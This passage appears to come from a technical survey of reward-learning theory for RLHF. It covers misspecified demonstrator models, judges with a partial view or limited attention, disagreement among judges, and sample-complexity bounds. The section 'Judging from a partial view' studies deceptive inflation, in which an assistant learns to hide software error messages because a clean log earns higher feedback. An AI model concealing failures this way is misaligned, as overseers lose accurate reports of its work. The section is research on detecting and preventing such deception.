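Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. If the learner needs only the best policy, the person can depart considerably from the noisily rational model. The learner assumes that the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one, so it succeeds whenever that is true, however irregular the person's other choices are.

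Ranking all policies correctly is harder, because λ, the randomness of the demonstrator's choices, has to be the same in every state. Misjudging its value doesn't change the ranking, since assuming twice the true λ only doubles every inferred reward. But suppose the demonstrator in the three-state task is five times noisier when she has found a source. She uses it 55% of the time instead of 73%, and the learner estimates the advantage of using it as 0.2 instead of 1. The learner still identifies the best policy, but it rates searching and then ignoring the source as 0.06 better than answering at once, when it is really 0.3 worse.

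A wrong discount factor can also make the learner miss the best policy. Suppose the person uses γ = 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.5. Her choices show that searching is worth 0.15 more than answering at once, and that using a source is worth 1 more than ignoring it. One reward that fits gives 0.6 for searching, 0.2 for answering at once, −1 for using the source and −2 for ignoring it. With γ = 0.5, searching is worth 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35, which is 0.15 more than answering at once. With the correct γ, searching is worth only 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 for answering at once, so a system that optimises this reward will answer at once. Larger rewards can produce the same failure even if the learner assumes γ = 0.89. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities allows such failures. A known limit on the size of the rewards would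 limit the harm.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. With λ = 1, a person chooses an action that is better by 0.01 about 50.25% of the time, and one that is worse by 0.01 about 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency therefore reverses the inferred preference. If the gap really is 0.01, the mistake does almost no harm, but a very noisy person with a strong preference behaves in the same way, and for them the mistake could be serious. Skalse and Abate showed that this problem affects every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward.

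According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in experiments that wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduced these errors. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

### Judging from a partial view

A judge who reasons perfectly well can still give misleading feedback if she sees only part of what the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a judge who, after seeing an observation o, gives each course of events s a probability B(s|o). She scores the observation by the average total reward under these beliefs, and her comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with that score. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between what she believes happened and what did. If the course of events fully determines the observation,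 the learner can infer from unlimited comparisons how good the behaviour looks to her, and training maximises that.

Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that working software is worth 1, broken software is worth −1, and the delay from a repair subtracts 0.2. The judge reads only the log and believes that 95% of clean logs come from working software. She therefore values a clean log at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

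| What happens | What the log shows | True reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works first time | Nothing unusual | 1 | 0.9 |
| It fails and the assistant repairs it | An error and a repair | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It fails and the assistant hides the error | Nothing unusual | −1 | 0.9 |
| It fails and the assistant stops | An error | −1 | −1 |

After a failure, the judge scores hiding the error higher than fixing it, so the trained assistant hides it and loses 1.8 in true reward. The judge's belief may have been accurate at first, when the assistant rarely hid anything. But if a fifth of installations fail and the trained assistant hides every failure, only 80% of clean logs come from working software. A clean log is then worth 0.6 on average, less than a repair. A judge who knew the new policy would notice this. Lang and colleagues confirm that apparent and true reward agree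 on average for an ideal judge who knows the exact policy, but they consider such a judge unrealistic.

The assistant can also make the opposite error and spend effort on reassuring the judge. When an installation works first time, its true reward is 1 but its apparent reward is 0.9. If the assistant could prove success with a long report, the apparent reward might rise to 0.95 while the true reward fell to 0.95. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden error deceptive inflation. They prove that a policy that maximises apparent reward but not true reward must show at least one of the two. Such a policy looks at least as good as the truly best policy but is worse, so its apparent reward minus its true reward must be higher on average. This can happen only if the judge overestimates more or underestimates less.

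The true reward may still be recoverable if the learner knows the judge's beliefs. Comparisons reveal her score for each kind of log, up to a constant, and each score is a known weighted average of unknown rewards, so the learner must solve a set of linear equations. It can't detect any change to the rewards that leaves all these averages the same. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. The table has four courses of events but only three kinds of log. Raising the reward of a hidden failure by 19 and lowering that of a first-time success by 1 keeps the clean log's score at 0.9, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1. Even with a perfect model of the judge, the learner can't tell from her comparisons that hiding an error is bad.

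Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, reduce the ambiguity by assuming that people judge a few features of an outcome rather than every detail. Suppose the judge cares only about whether the software works, whether it is broken and whether there was a delay. When she sees a clean log, she believes there is a 95% chance that the software works and a 5% chance that it is broken. She takes an error to mean that it is broken, and a repair to mean that it works but was delayed. The three equations now have a single solution, up to a constant, with rewards of 1 for working, −1 for broken and −0.2 for a delay. The learner can infer that a hidden failure is worth −1, although the judge never knowingly saw one. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears whenever linear combinations of the judge's beliefs cover every combination of features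 that can occur.

A moderate error in the assumed beliefs need not ruin the result. A learner that assumed 90% instead of 95% would value working software at 1.11 and still rank the hidden failure far below the repair. Lang and Forré also prove that a different belief model can replace the true one if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. Their preliminary proposal is to build such a model from a large AI model's internal representations. Their results only partly answer AISI's question about rewards over hidden states, because they cover the case where the judge's view is limited but the system in training sees everything.

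### Near-ties and unnoticed flaws

Judges can have all the evidence in front of them and still miss what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with two additions to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ = b + α · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)).

The multiplier α ≥ 0 measures how much of the true difference the judge takes in, and b is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer or the first response. Both can differ from pair to pair. With b = 0 and α = 1, 52.5% of judges prefer the better response when the reward gap is 0.1. The percentage is the same with b = 0, α = 0.05 and a gap of 2. The responses are nearly tied in the first case, but in the second case one of them has a serious flaw that few judges notice. No number of votes can distinguish the two cases, because when b = 0 the votes depend only on the product of α and the gap.

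If b can take any value for each pair, every reward fits every set of votes. If b is always 0, the votes show which response in each pair is better, but not by how much. Finding the better response still takes many votes when attention is low. For the gap of 2 with α = 0.05, Xing's bound implies that any method needs at least 325 votes to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error. With full attention, the bound is only 2 votes.

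Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Of the three answers about South Africa's president, A is correct, B is outdated, and C is a long biography of the wrong man. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. B and C name the same man, so judges easily see that C only adds padding, and 62% prefer B. Judges need to know who is president to see that A is better than B or C, and only 52.5% prefer A in each case. The majority is right in all three comparisons, but the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B above A. This case follows an example of Xing's. No set of rewards fits the votes exactly, because the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C, which would require 0.6 for A over C, but the votes give 0.1. The fitted rewards are a compromise, and B's clear win over C raises its reward above A's.

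Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but a single score per model still describes the votes quite well. The excess may have other causes, since the data combine many prompts and many people.

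Response times might help separate the two cases. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made a total of 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so it carried information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. All of these differences were visible, however, so the experiment didn't test how quickly people answer when they never notice a factual error.

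### Judges who want different things

Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons treats disagreement as error, but people may want different things. *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a 2026 paper on pairwise preference learning, suggests that some people may also have had no preference but been forced to choose. Average choices can't distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose a company wants to know which of two response styles, X or Y, gives its users the higher average reward. Each user compares the two once, following a personal Bradley-Terry model. In one population, a tenth of users prefer X by 5 and the rest prefer Y by 0.22. X wins 0.1 × 99.3% + 0.9 × 44.5% = 50% of the comparisons, and its average reward is higher by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If every user's preference were reversed, X would still win 50% of the comparisons, but Y would have the higher average reward. The company would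 see the same data in both cases, so it could not tell which style to choose.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference of 5 is 23 times as strong as one of 0.22, but it moves the vote share only about nine times as far from 50%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same problem arises for any curve that isn't a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

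In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much welfare can be lost because of this missing information. They scale each person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that she chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(η(r(y₁) − r(y₂))), where the inverse temperature η determines how reliably people choose what they value more. Welfare is the average reward across the population. A method's distortion is the highest welfare any policy could achieve divided by the welfare the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

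If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

once there are many possible responses. D is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and 5.0 for η = 10. More reliable judges make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information. For η = 5, about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a method can only guess which response is special. The special response has a welfare of 0.20 and each other response 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5. If people make two or more comparisons each, the bound still applies to any method that never gives more than an equal share of the probability to a response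 that loses every majority contest.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It sets up a game in which two policies each produce a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. The method returns a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every policy allowed in the game. With the votes on A, B and C above and no KL limit, that policy always produces A, which beats both alternatives. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes several responses.

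The guarantee has a short proof. Let U be a policy's welfare, π the Nash policy and π* the allowed policy with the highest welfare. Gölz and colleagues place straight lines above and below the logistic curve and obtain

P(π beats π*) − 1/2 ≤ η · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π*)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

The left side can't be negative because π wins at least half the time against π*, so U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(η). The argument also holds when a KL limit keeps policies near the reference policy.

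### Voting rules hidden in reward models

RLHF can do worse because, with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly chosen competitor, a voting rule called the Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion without a KL limit grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially. In their example, most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never gives. The two responses that the policy can choose between get their scores mainly from comparisons with that third one, and the worse of the two scores higher. This failure requires the comparison data to differ greatly from the reference policy. A 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues has the more favourable subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

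The Borda count also makes the result depend on which responses developers sample. With the votes on A, B and C, the fitted reward puts B first if C makes up more than about 20% of the sampled responses, and A first if it makes up less. Adding paraphrases of C can therefore change the winner even if nobody's preferences change. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

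When the reward must be a weighted sum of features, as in many theoretical models of RLHF, the fitted reward may rank one response below another even though everyone prefers the first. In the simplest case, no weighted sum can match the shared preference. If length is the only feature, for example, a weighted sum can favour short answers or long ones but never medium ones. Ge and colleagues proved that the failure can occur even when every person's own ranking comes from such a sum, so that a reward respecting the unanimous choice exists. The same few weights must fit all the comparisons, and the fitting method may get a unanimous pair wrong to do better on others.

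Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, looked for the smallest total correction to individual responses' weighted-sum scores that would respect all unanimous choices, and majority choices where these don't form a cycle. New responses have no such corrections, so they are scored by the weighted sum alone. On a dataset of human deliberation, a version of the method that also penalises the weighted sum's own errors violated these rules 16% less often than ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting.

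### Asking each judge for more

Asking each judge for more than a pairwise comparison recovers some of the missing information. Consider three responses, X, Y and Z. In one population, everyone is indifferent. In another, half the people prefer X to both others by 5, and the other half prefer both others to X by 5. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair. But when judges choose the best of the three, X wins 33% of the time in the first population and 49% in the second. This is because a three-way choice depends on whether the same person prefers X to both Y and Z, and in the divided population, people who prefer X to one usually prefer it to the other.

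Two comparisons from the same person work in a similar way. Among people who chose X over Y, 50% also choose X over Z in the indifferent population and 99% do in the divided one. The difference between the populations matters if developers care about how evenly rewards are spread. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average reward as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but many people would consider the first fairer.

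Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in models where rewards are weighted sums of features. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't reveal how people's rewards for different responses vary together, while best-of-three choices can, and gives an efficient way to estimate these correlations from finite data. These theorems assume that the learner knows how each person turns rewards into choices, and even best-of-three choices won't expose a flaw that none of the judges noticed.

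## How many comparisons are needed

Even if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and share one true reward, a learner must estimate that reward from a limited sample of their choices. The number of comparisons it needs depends on whether it must rank responses or estimate how much their rewards differ.

### One pair of responses

If the reward gap between two responses is d, each judge prefers the better one with probability σ(d). By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that most of n judges prefer the worse one is at most exp(−2n(σ(d) − 1/2)²). Setting this to 5% gives

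n = log(20) / (2(σ(d) − 1/2)²).

For a small gap d, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 24/d² comparisons, so halving the gap quadruples the number. At a gap of 0.1 it gives about 2,400, although about 1,080 are enough. Xing's lower bound for votes this evenly split was 325, so any method needs many comparisons when the gap is small.

Mistakes about small gaps do little harm, though. A developer who accepts a regret of up to ε can ignore any gap smaller than ε, so about 24/ε² comparisons are enough for one pair. Most bounds in preference learning have this 1/ε² rate.

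Measuring a gap is a different task. If the true gap is d, an estimate from n comparisons has a variance of about (2 + e^d + e^(−d))/n. The table compares the two tasks.

| Reward gap | Judges who prefer the better response | Comparisons to rank the pair with 95% confidence | Variance factor | Comparisons to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 2,400 | 4.0 | about 400 |
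| 0.2 | 55.0% | about 600 | 4.0 | about 400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11 | 9.5 | about 950 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 6 | about 3,000 | about 300,000 |

Large gaps take many comparisons to measure because they have to be estimated from how often the worse response wins, which is rare. At a gap of 8, it wins about once in 3,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 9 about once in 8,100. In either case, a thousand comparisons would probably include no wins for the worse response.

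A learner needs many more comparisons to rank two good responses if it compares each only with a bad one. Suppose A scores 8 higher than a poor response W, and B scores 7 higher than W. Judges comparing A with B directly would settle which is better in 29 comparisons. Inferring this from comparisons with W would take roughly 11,000 comparisons for each response. If score gaps can be as large as R, a worst-case bound therefore includes a factor of at least about e^R.

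### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed how to use comparisons to run many existing algorithms for reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. The learner picks one baseline, which in a task with many steps is a complete course of behaviour. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of another option, people compare that option with the baseline, and the algorithm receives the log-odds of the option's win rate. If B is the baseline, A's reward from the earlier survey of 100 people would be 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.23. The method therefore needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards.

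Such an algorithm may need millions of rewards, so collecting 100 comparisons for each one is impractical. The learner instead keeps track of every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. If these functions all assign nearly the same reward to a new response, the learner gives the algorithm that reward without requesting more comparisons. The number of comparisons then depends on the complexity of the class of possible reward functions, not on how long the algorithm runs. Wang, Liu and Jin also covered preferences that no reward function can explain, by reducing the problem to finding an equilibrium of a game.

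The number of comparisons needed depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is much worse than the responses the algorithm is considering, every comparison involves a large gap, and the number needed again includes the factor of e^R.

### Better opponents

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding $\exp(R_{max})$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, found the same weakness in online RLHF, where developers collect new comparisons as the model trains. Several methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, it wins almost every time, so the comparisons no longer show how to improve it further.

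Their remedy is to replace the opponent at intervals. In each interval, the learner looks for a policy whose win rate against a fixed opponent is close to the best policy's, and that policy becomes the next opponent. If the best policy's response has a reward 8 higher than the opponent's, it wins 99.97% of the time. A response with a win rate 10 percentage points lower still wins about 90% of the time, so its reward is about 2.2 higher than the opponent's. Each interval therefore improves the opponent substantially until it is close to the best policy. After that, the gaps are small, and a small shortfall in win rate means a small shortfall in reward.

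With about R intervals, where R is the reward range, the method finds a policy with regret below ε using on the order of dR⁷ log(M/δ)/ε² comparisons. Here M is the number of candidate reward functions, and the theorem assumes that one of them is the true one and that preference probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. This was the first bound for online RLHF to grow polynomially with R. But if we ignore constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21, where the lowest-reward response would beat the highest-reward one less than once in a billion comparisons. The theorem has no matching lower bound, so the seventh power may be unnecessary. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were small. After three rounds, the new method had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for repeated Direct Preference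 Optimization (DPO).

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, removed the exponential factor from the main term of the regret for much more general reward functions. Their algorithm chooses both responses together, looking for a pair with high estimated rewards whose reward gap still varies among the reward functions that fit the data. As learning proceeds, both responses come close to the best one, so the gap between their rewards approaches 0 and the variance factor approaches 4. The main term of the total regret over T rounds grows as √T, as it does for a learner that sees rewards directly.

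The exponential factor still appears in a term that grows more slowly with T. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the factor is about 22,000, and √T doesn't reach that until T is about 485 million. Depending on the other quantities in the two terms, the slower-growing term could still be the larger one for any realistic number of comparisons.

### Learning from comparisons already collected

Developers often have to work with a fixed set of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood satisfies

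root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps ≤ C · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where the average runs over the n pairs that people compared and C is a fixed constant. The factor 1/γ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R) is the variance factor at the largest gap R that the model allows.

LLaMA 7B produces a list of 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues. Bringing √(d/n) down to 0.1 would therefore take about 410,000 comparisons, before allowing for C and 1/γ. The bound is probably loose for large gaps. The number of comparisons it requires grows as 1/γ², which is about 9 million at R = 8, while the calculation for a single pair gave a factor of about 3,000. The two differ because the proof treats every vote as if it were as noisy as possible.

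A small average error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses. We can picture them as differing in whether they cite an invented source, which has a weight of −1, and whether they include a summary, which has a weight of 0.1:

| Response | True reward |
|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Invented source and summary | −0.9 |
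| Invented source only | −1 |

All but one of the n judges compare the two responses that cite an invented source. The remaining judge compares "invented source only" with "neither", and has a 27% chance of preferring the invented source. If that happens, the fitted weight on invented sources is positive, so a greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response, cites an invented source and has a regret of at least 1. Its expected regret is therefore at least about 0.27 no matter how large n is, even though the average error on the compared pairs shrinks to zero as n grows.

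Pessimism fixes this. The learner collects every set of weights that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best fit. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these sets would give it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example, a single comparison leaves the weight on invented sources very uncertain, so both responses that cite one get a low score. The other n − 1 comparisons fix the weight on summaries, so "summary only" scores just under 0.1 and wins. It can win even though no judge compared it with another response, because the data covered its features.

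The proof is short. Let J(π) be a policy's true value, Ĵ(π) its pessimistic score, π* the best policy and π̂ the one the learner chooses. If the true weights are among those that the learner considers, then Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂). Since the learner chose π̂, we also have Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*). It follows that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*).

The regret is therefore at most the learner's uncertainty about the best policy, and uncertainty about bad responses doesn't increase this bound. The final bound is the estimation error above multiplied by a coverage coefficient Λ, which grows as the comparisons provide less information about the features of the best policy's responses. In the example, Λ is close to 1. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover the best policy poorly, the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

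Developers can't run this procedure exactly on a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties for diverging from the reference policy work partly as a substitute.

Coverage also depends on how the comparisons link the responses. Suppose developers have ten responses with equal rewards and a budget of 900 comparisons. If they arrange the responses in a chain and compare each neighbouring pair 100 times, the estimated reward gap between the two ends has a standard error of 0.6. If they compare all 45 pairs 20 times each, every estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) describes a result by Pukdee and colleagues that the number of comparisons needed to rank responses correctly depends on these links and on the size of the reward gaps.

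### Whether another method could do better

To prove a lower bound, theorists construct several versions of a problem that produce almost the same comparisons but require different policies. A learner that does well on one version must do badly on another. Zhu and colleagues used such a construction to show that every method has regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage coefficient Λ. No method can therefore improve on how pessimism's regret scales with the number of features, the number of comparisons and the coverage. The lower bound contains no factor for the reward range, so it doesn't show that 1/γ is necessary.

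The upper and lower bounds also differ when the learner can choose which pairs to ask about. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies a learner that must find the preferred response in every pair. The main term of its upper bound is at most (2 + e^B + e^(−B))/8 times the corresponding term in the lower bound, where B is the largest reward gap between paired responses. This limit is about 1.2 for B = 2, so the main terms nearly match, but about 373 for B = 8.

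Protecting users' privacy increases the number of comparisons needed. In Cho and Sun (2026), *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, the learner limits how much any one user's data can affect the fitted reward, which adds a separate term to the error. The result matches a lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for some combinations of sample size and privacy level.

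### How a KL penalty changes the rate

The 1/ε² rate arises because a policy that always picks the top-scoring response can switch completely when the estimated reward changes slightly. A KL penalty makes the policy change smoothly. Let π* now be the best policy for the KL-regularised objective with the true reward. Any other policy π scores exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*) lower than π* on this objective.

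In the running example, π* answers A 40.5% of the time at β = 1. If the learner overestimates the gap by 0.2, its policy answers A 45.4% of the time and the loss is 0.0049. If it overestimates by 0.1, the loss is 0.0012. Halving the error divides the loss by four because the objective is almost flat near its peak. In general, the loss is about 1/(2β) times the variance of the reward error across responses drawn from π*. With n comparisons, the error shrinks as 1/√n, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. Reducing the expected loss to 0.01 takes about 61 comparisons in this example, and reducing it to 0.005 takes about 123. Without the penalty, halving the tolerated loss would require four times as many comparisons.

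Zhao and co-authors established this faster rate for one-step problems. According to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Zhao's group proved that regret grows only as log T when the learner collects data as it goes, and that on the order of 1/ε samples are enough for a fixed dataset that covers the best policy. The upper and lower bounds match whether ε is smaller or larger than β.

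Wu and colleagues extended the online result to a broad family of penalties, using Bradley-Terry comparisons and a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one. The main step again bounds the loss by the squared reward error. One of their algorithms adds a bonus to uncertain rewards, and this bonus usually takes a lot of computation. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a regret bound for a less computationally demanding method that follows the current estimate without a bonus.

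The faster rate applies to a more lenient measure of success. In the example, π* gives the wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the untrained reference policy does so 80% of the time, even though its regularised loss is only 0.095. A developer who wants the response with the highest true reward has to make β small. If the reference policy gives k responses equal probability, keeping the loss in true reward to at most about ε requires β of about ε/log k. A sample size proportional to 1/(βε) then becomes proportional to (log k)/ε², which is the slower 1/ε² rate again apart from the factor log k.

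Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended the matching bounds to tasks with many steps in November 2026. The rewards are known in this setting, and each sample is an observed transition from one state to the next, so the result does not count human comparisons. With K state-action pairs and an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor, the number of transitions needed is

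K · H³ / (ε · max(ε, β)),

apart from logarithmic factors and for ε that isn't too large. With K = 100, H = 10, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 1 million, compared with 10 million without a penalty. The best earlier bound of the 1/ε type grew as H⁵. Liu traces the H³ to states that a policy visits repeatedly, where the same estimation error counts each time. If the policy can't return to any state-action pair with an uncertain outcome, H² is enough in the limit of many samples.

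### Fitting a reward first or the policy directly

Two-stage RLHF and DPO end with the same policy if they have unlimited comparisons and sufficiently flexible networks. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when a network is too limited to represent the right answer.

For example, suppose that the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, their true rewards are 3, 0 and −1, and β = 1. A limited network can't distinguish the best response from the worst, perhaps because both are long, so it must treat them alike.

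- If only the policy network is limited, two-stage learning finds the true rewards. The two long responses have an average reward of 1, so the policy gives them 84% of the probability, which is the best it can do. DPO instead fits their average win rate against the short response. This is 61%, which corresponds to a reward of only 0.45, so DPO gives them 76%.
- If only the reward network is limited, it assigns both long responses a reward of 0.45, and the policy gives each of them 38%. DPO has no separate reward network and finds the best policy, which gives the best response 94%.
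- If both networks have the same limitation, both methods give the long responses 76%.

Shi and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. When the policy network is limited, two-stage learning is never worse than DPO and sometimes better. The reverse holds when the reward network is limited. Collecting fresh comparisons during DPO does not always make up for a limited policy network, but it can beat both standard methods when the two networks share a limitation.

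They also argue that a policy network is more likely to fall short than a reward network of the same size. A reward network scores finished responses, whereas a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so its policy has to account for how every possible continuation would score. This may explain why OpenAI could train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

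Reward learning and DPO can also differ when both networks are flexible enough but data are limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. Reward learning can exploit this, and its error after n comparisons is at most about √(k log d/n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With d = 4,096, k = 10 and n = 10,000, these bounds are 0.09 and 0.41, ignoring constants. The advantage is proved only for moderate amounts of data, because d/n shrinks faster and drops below the reward-learning bound at about 200,000 comparisons.

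### Scores or differences between scores

Developers who have numerical scores, such as ratings from people or from an automatic checker, can fit either the scores themselves or the differences between them. Experiments comparing the two have given mixed results. Lee, Kim and colleagues analysed the choice in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (September 2026) for data with several scored responses to each prompt. They assume that each score is the sum of a part the model can learn, an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt, and noise.

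Ignoring the prompt's contribution to the score can reverse a conclusion. Suppose long answers score 1 point lower than short ones on every prompt. On easy prompts, short answers score 8 and long ones 7, and the model writes long answers 80% of the time. On hard prompts, short answers score 3 and long ones 2, and the model writes long answers 20% of the time. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, long answers score 6 on average and short ones 4. Fitting the scores using length alone would therefore give long answers a 2-point advantage. Comparing answers to the same prompt gives the correct difference of −1, because the prompt's contribution cancels, as the free constant for each prompt does in Bradley-Terry comparisons.

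For a finite class of reward functions, Lee and colleagues' bound for fitting scores includes a term for this bias, which more data do not reduce. Their bound for fitting differences has no such term. Both bounds also include an error term that grows with the range of the scores. This term shrinks with the number of prompts when the learner fits scores and with the total number of responses when it fits differences, so with eight responses per prompt, it is eight times smaller for fitting differences. Comparing upper bounds can't by itself prove that one method is better, but Lee and colleagues also give a case in which fitting scores fails and fitting differences succeeds.

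When rewards are weighted sums of features, neither fitting the scores nor fitting their differences is always better, because differencing also discards information. Suppose the prompt contributes nothing to the scores, and the learner has 100 prompts with two scored responses each. The two responses to each prompt differ in length by 0.1 units, while lengths across the dataset have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated effect of length then has 400 times as much variance if the learner fits the differences instead of the scores. Differencing is worthwhile when the bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds, which depends on how much responses to the same prompt differ in the features that matter.

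## Which classes of reward can be learned at all

Bounds on the number of comparisons usually assume a class of rewards that theorists already know to be manageable, such as a finite list or weighted sums of a fixed number of features. A more basic question is which classes can be learned at all from finite data. Hanneke, Wang and Xu answered it in August 2026 for rewards that only mark each response as good or bad.

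The learner trains on m prompts, each with k marked responses, and then picks from k fresh candidates for a new prompt. Unlike best-of-N, it isn't given a reward to score them with. Let γ be the lowest probability, across prompts, that the reference policy gives a good response.

A class of rewards is learnable if, for every γ, ε and δ, there are finite k and m that keep the error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same k and m must work for every true reward in the class, every choice of prompts and every reference policy.

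### Marking every response

In classical learning theory, the learner must also be able to predict whether any given response is good. Whether this is possible depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of responses that the class can label as good or bad in every possible combination. Suppose each reward sets a length limit and accepts all responses up to that limit. A 100-word response can be good (with a limit of 150) or bad (with a limit of 50). But no limit accepts a longer response and rejects a shorter one, so the VC dimension is 1.

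If each reward also sets a minimum length, the class has VC dimension 2. It can mark two responses in all four ways, but it can't mark three in all eight, because no range of lengths includes 100 and 300 words but excludes 200.

A learner can use finite data to predict whether responses will be marked good or bad exactly when the reward class has finite VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, there are arbitrarily large sets of responses in which knowing the marks on some doesn't help predict the marks on the rest.

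### The alignment dimension

Picking one good response can be much easier than labeling every response as good or bad. For example, each reward in a class might accept exactly the responses within some length limit. The learner can then pick the shortest candidate without knowing the limit, because if any candidate is good, the shortest one is.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu therefore count the pairs of responses that rewards in the class can order in every possible combination. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, and several pairs may share a prompt. The class shatters a set of pairs if, for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some reward in the class accepts all the chosen responses and rejects all the others. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set of pairs that the class shatters.

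The alignment dimension is 0 for length limits and 1 for ranges of lengths. One range can accept 100 words and reject 200, and another can do the reverse, but no two pairs of lengths can have their orders set independently. That would require four ranges, each accepting a different combination of one length from each pair and rejecting the other two lengths. The two accepted lengths would have to be adjacent when all four are sorted, and four sorted lengths have only three adjacent pairs.

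The alignment dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, because a class that can freely set the order within each of d pairs can also freely mark one fixed response from each pair. The theorem is that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

### Choosing by tournament

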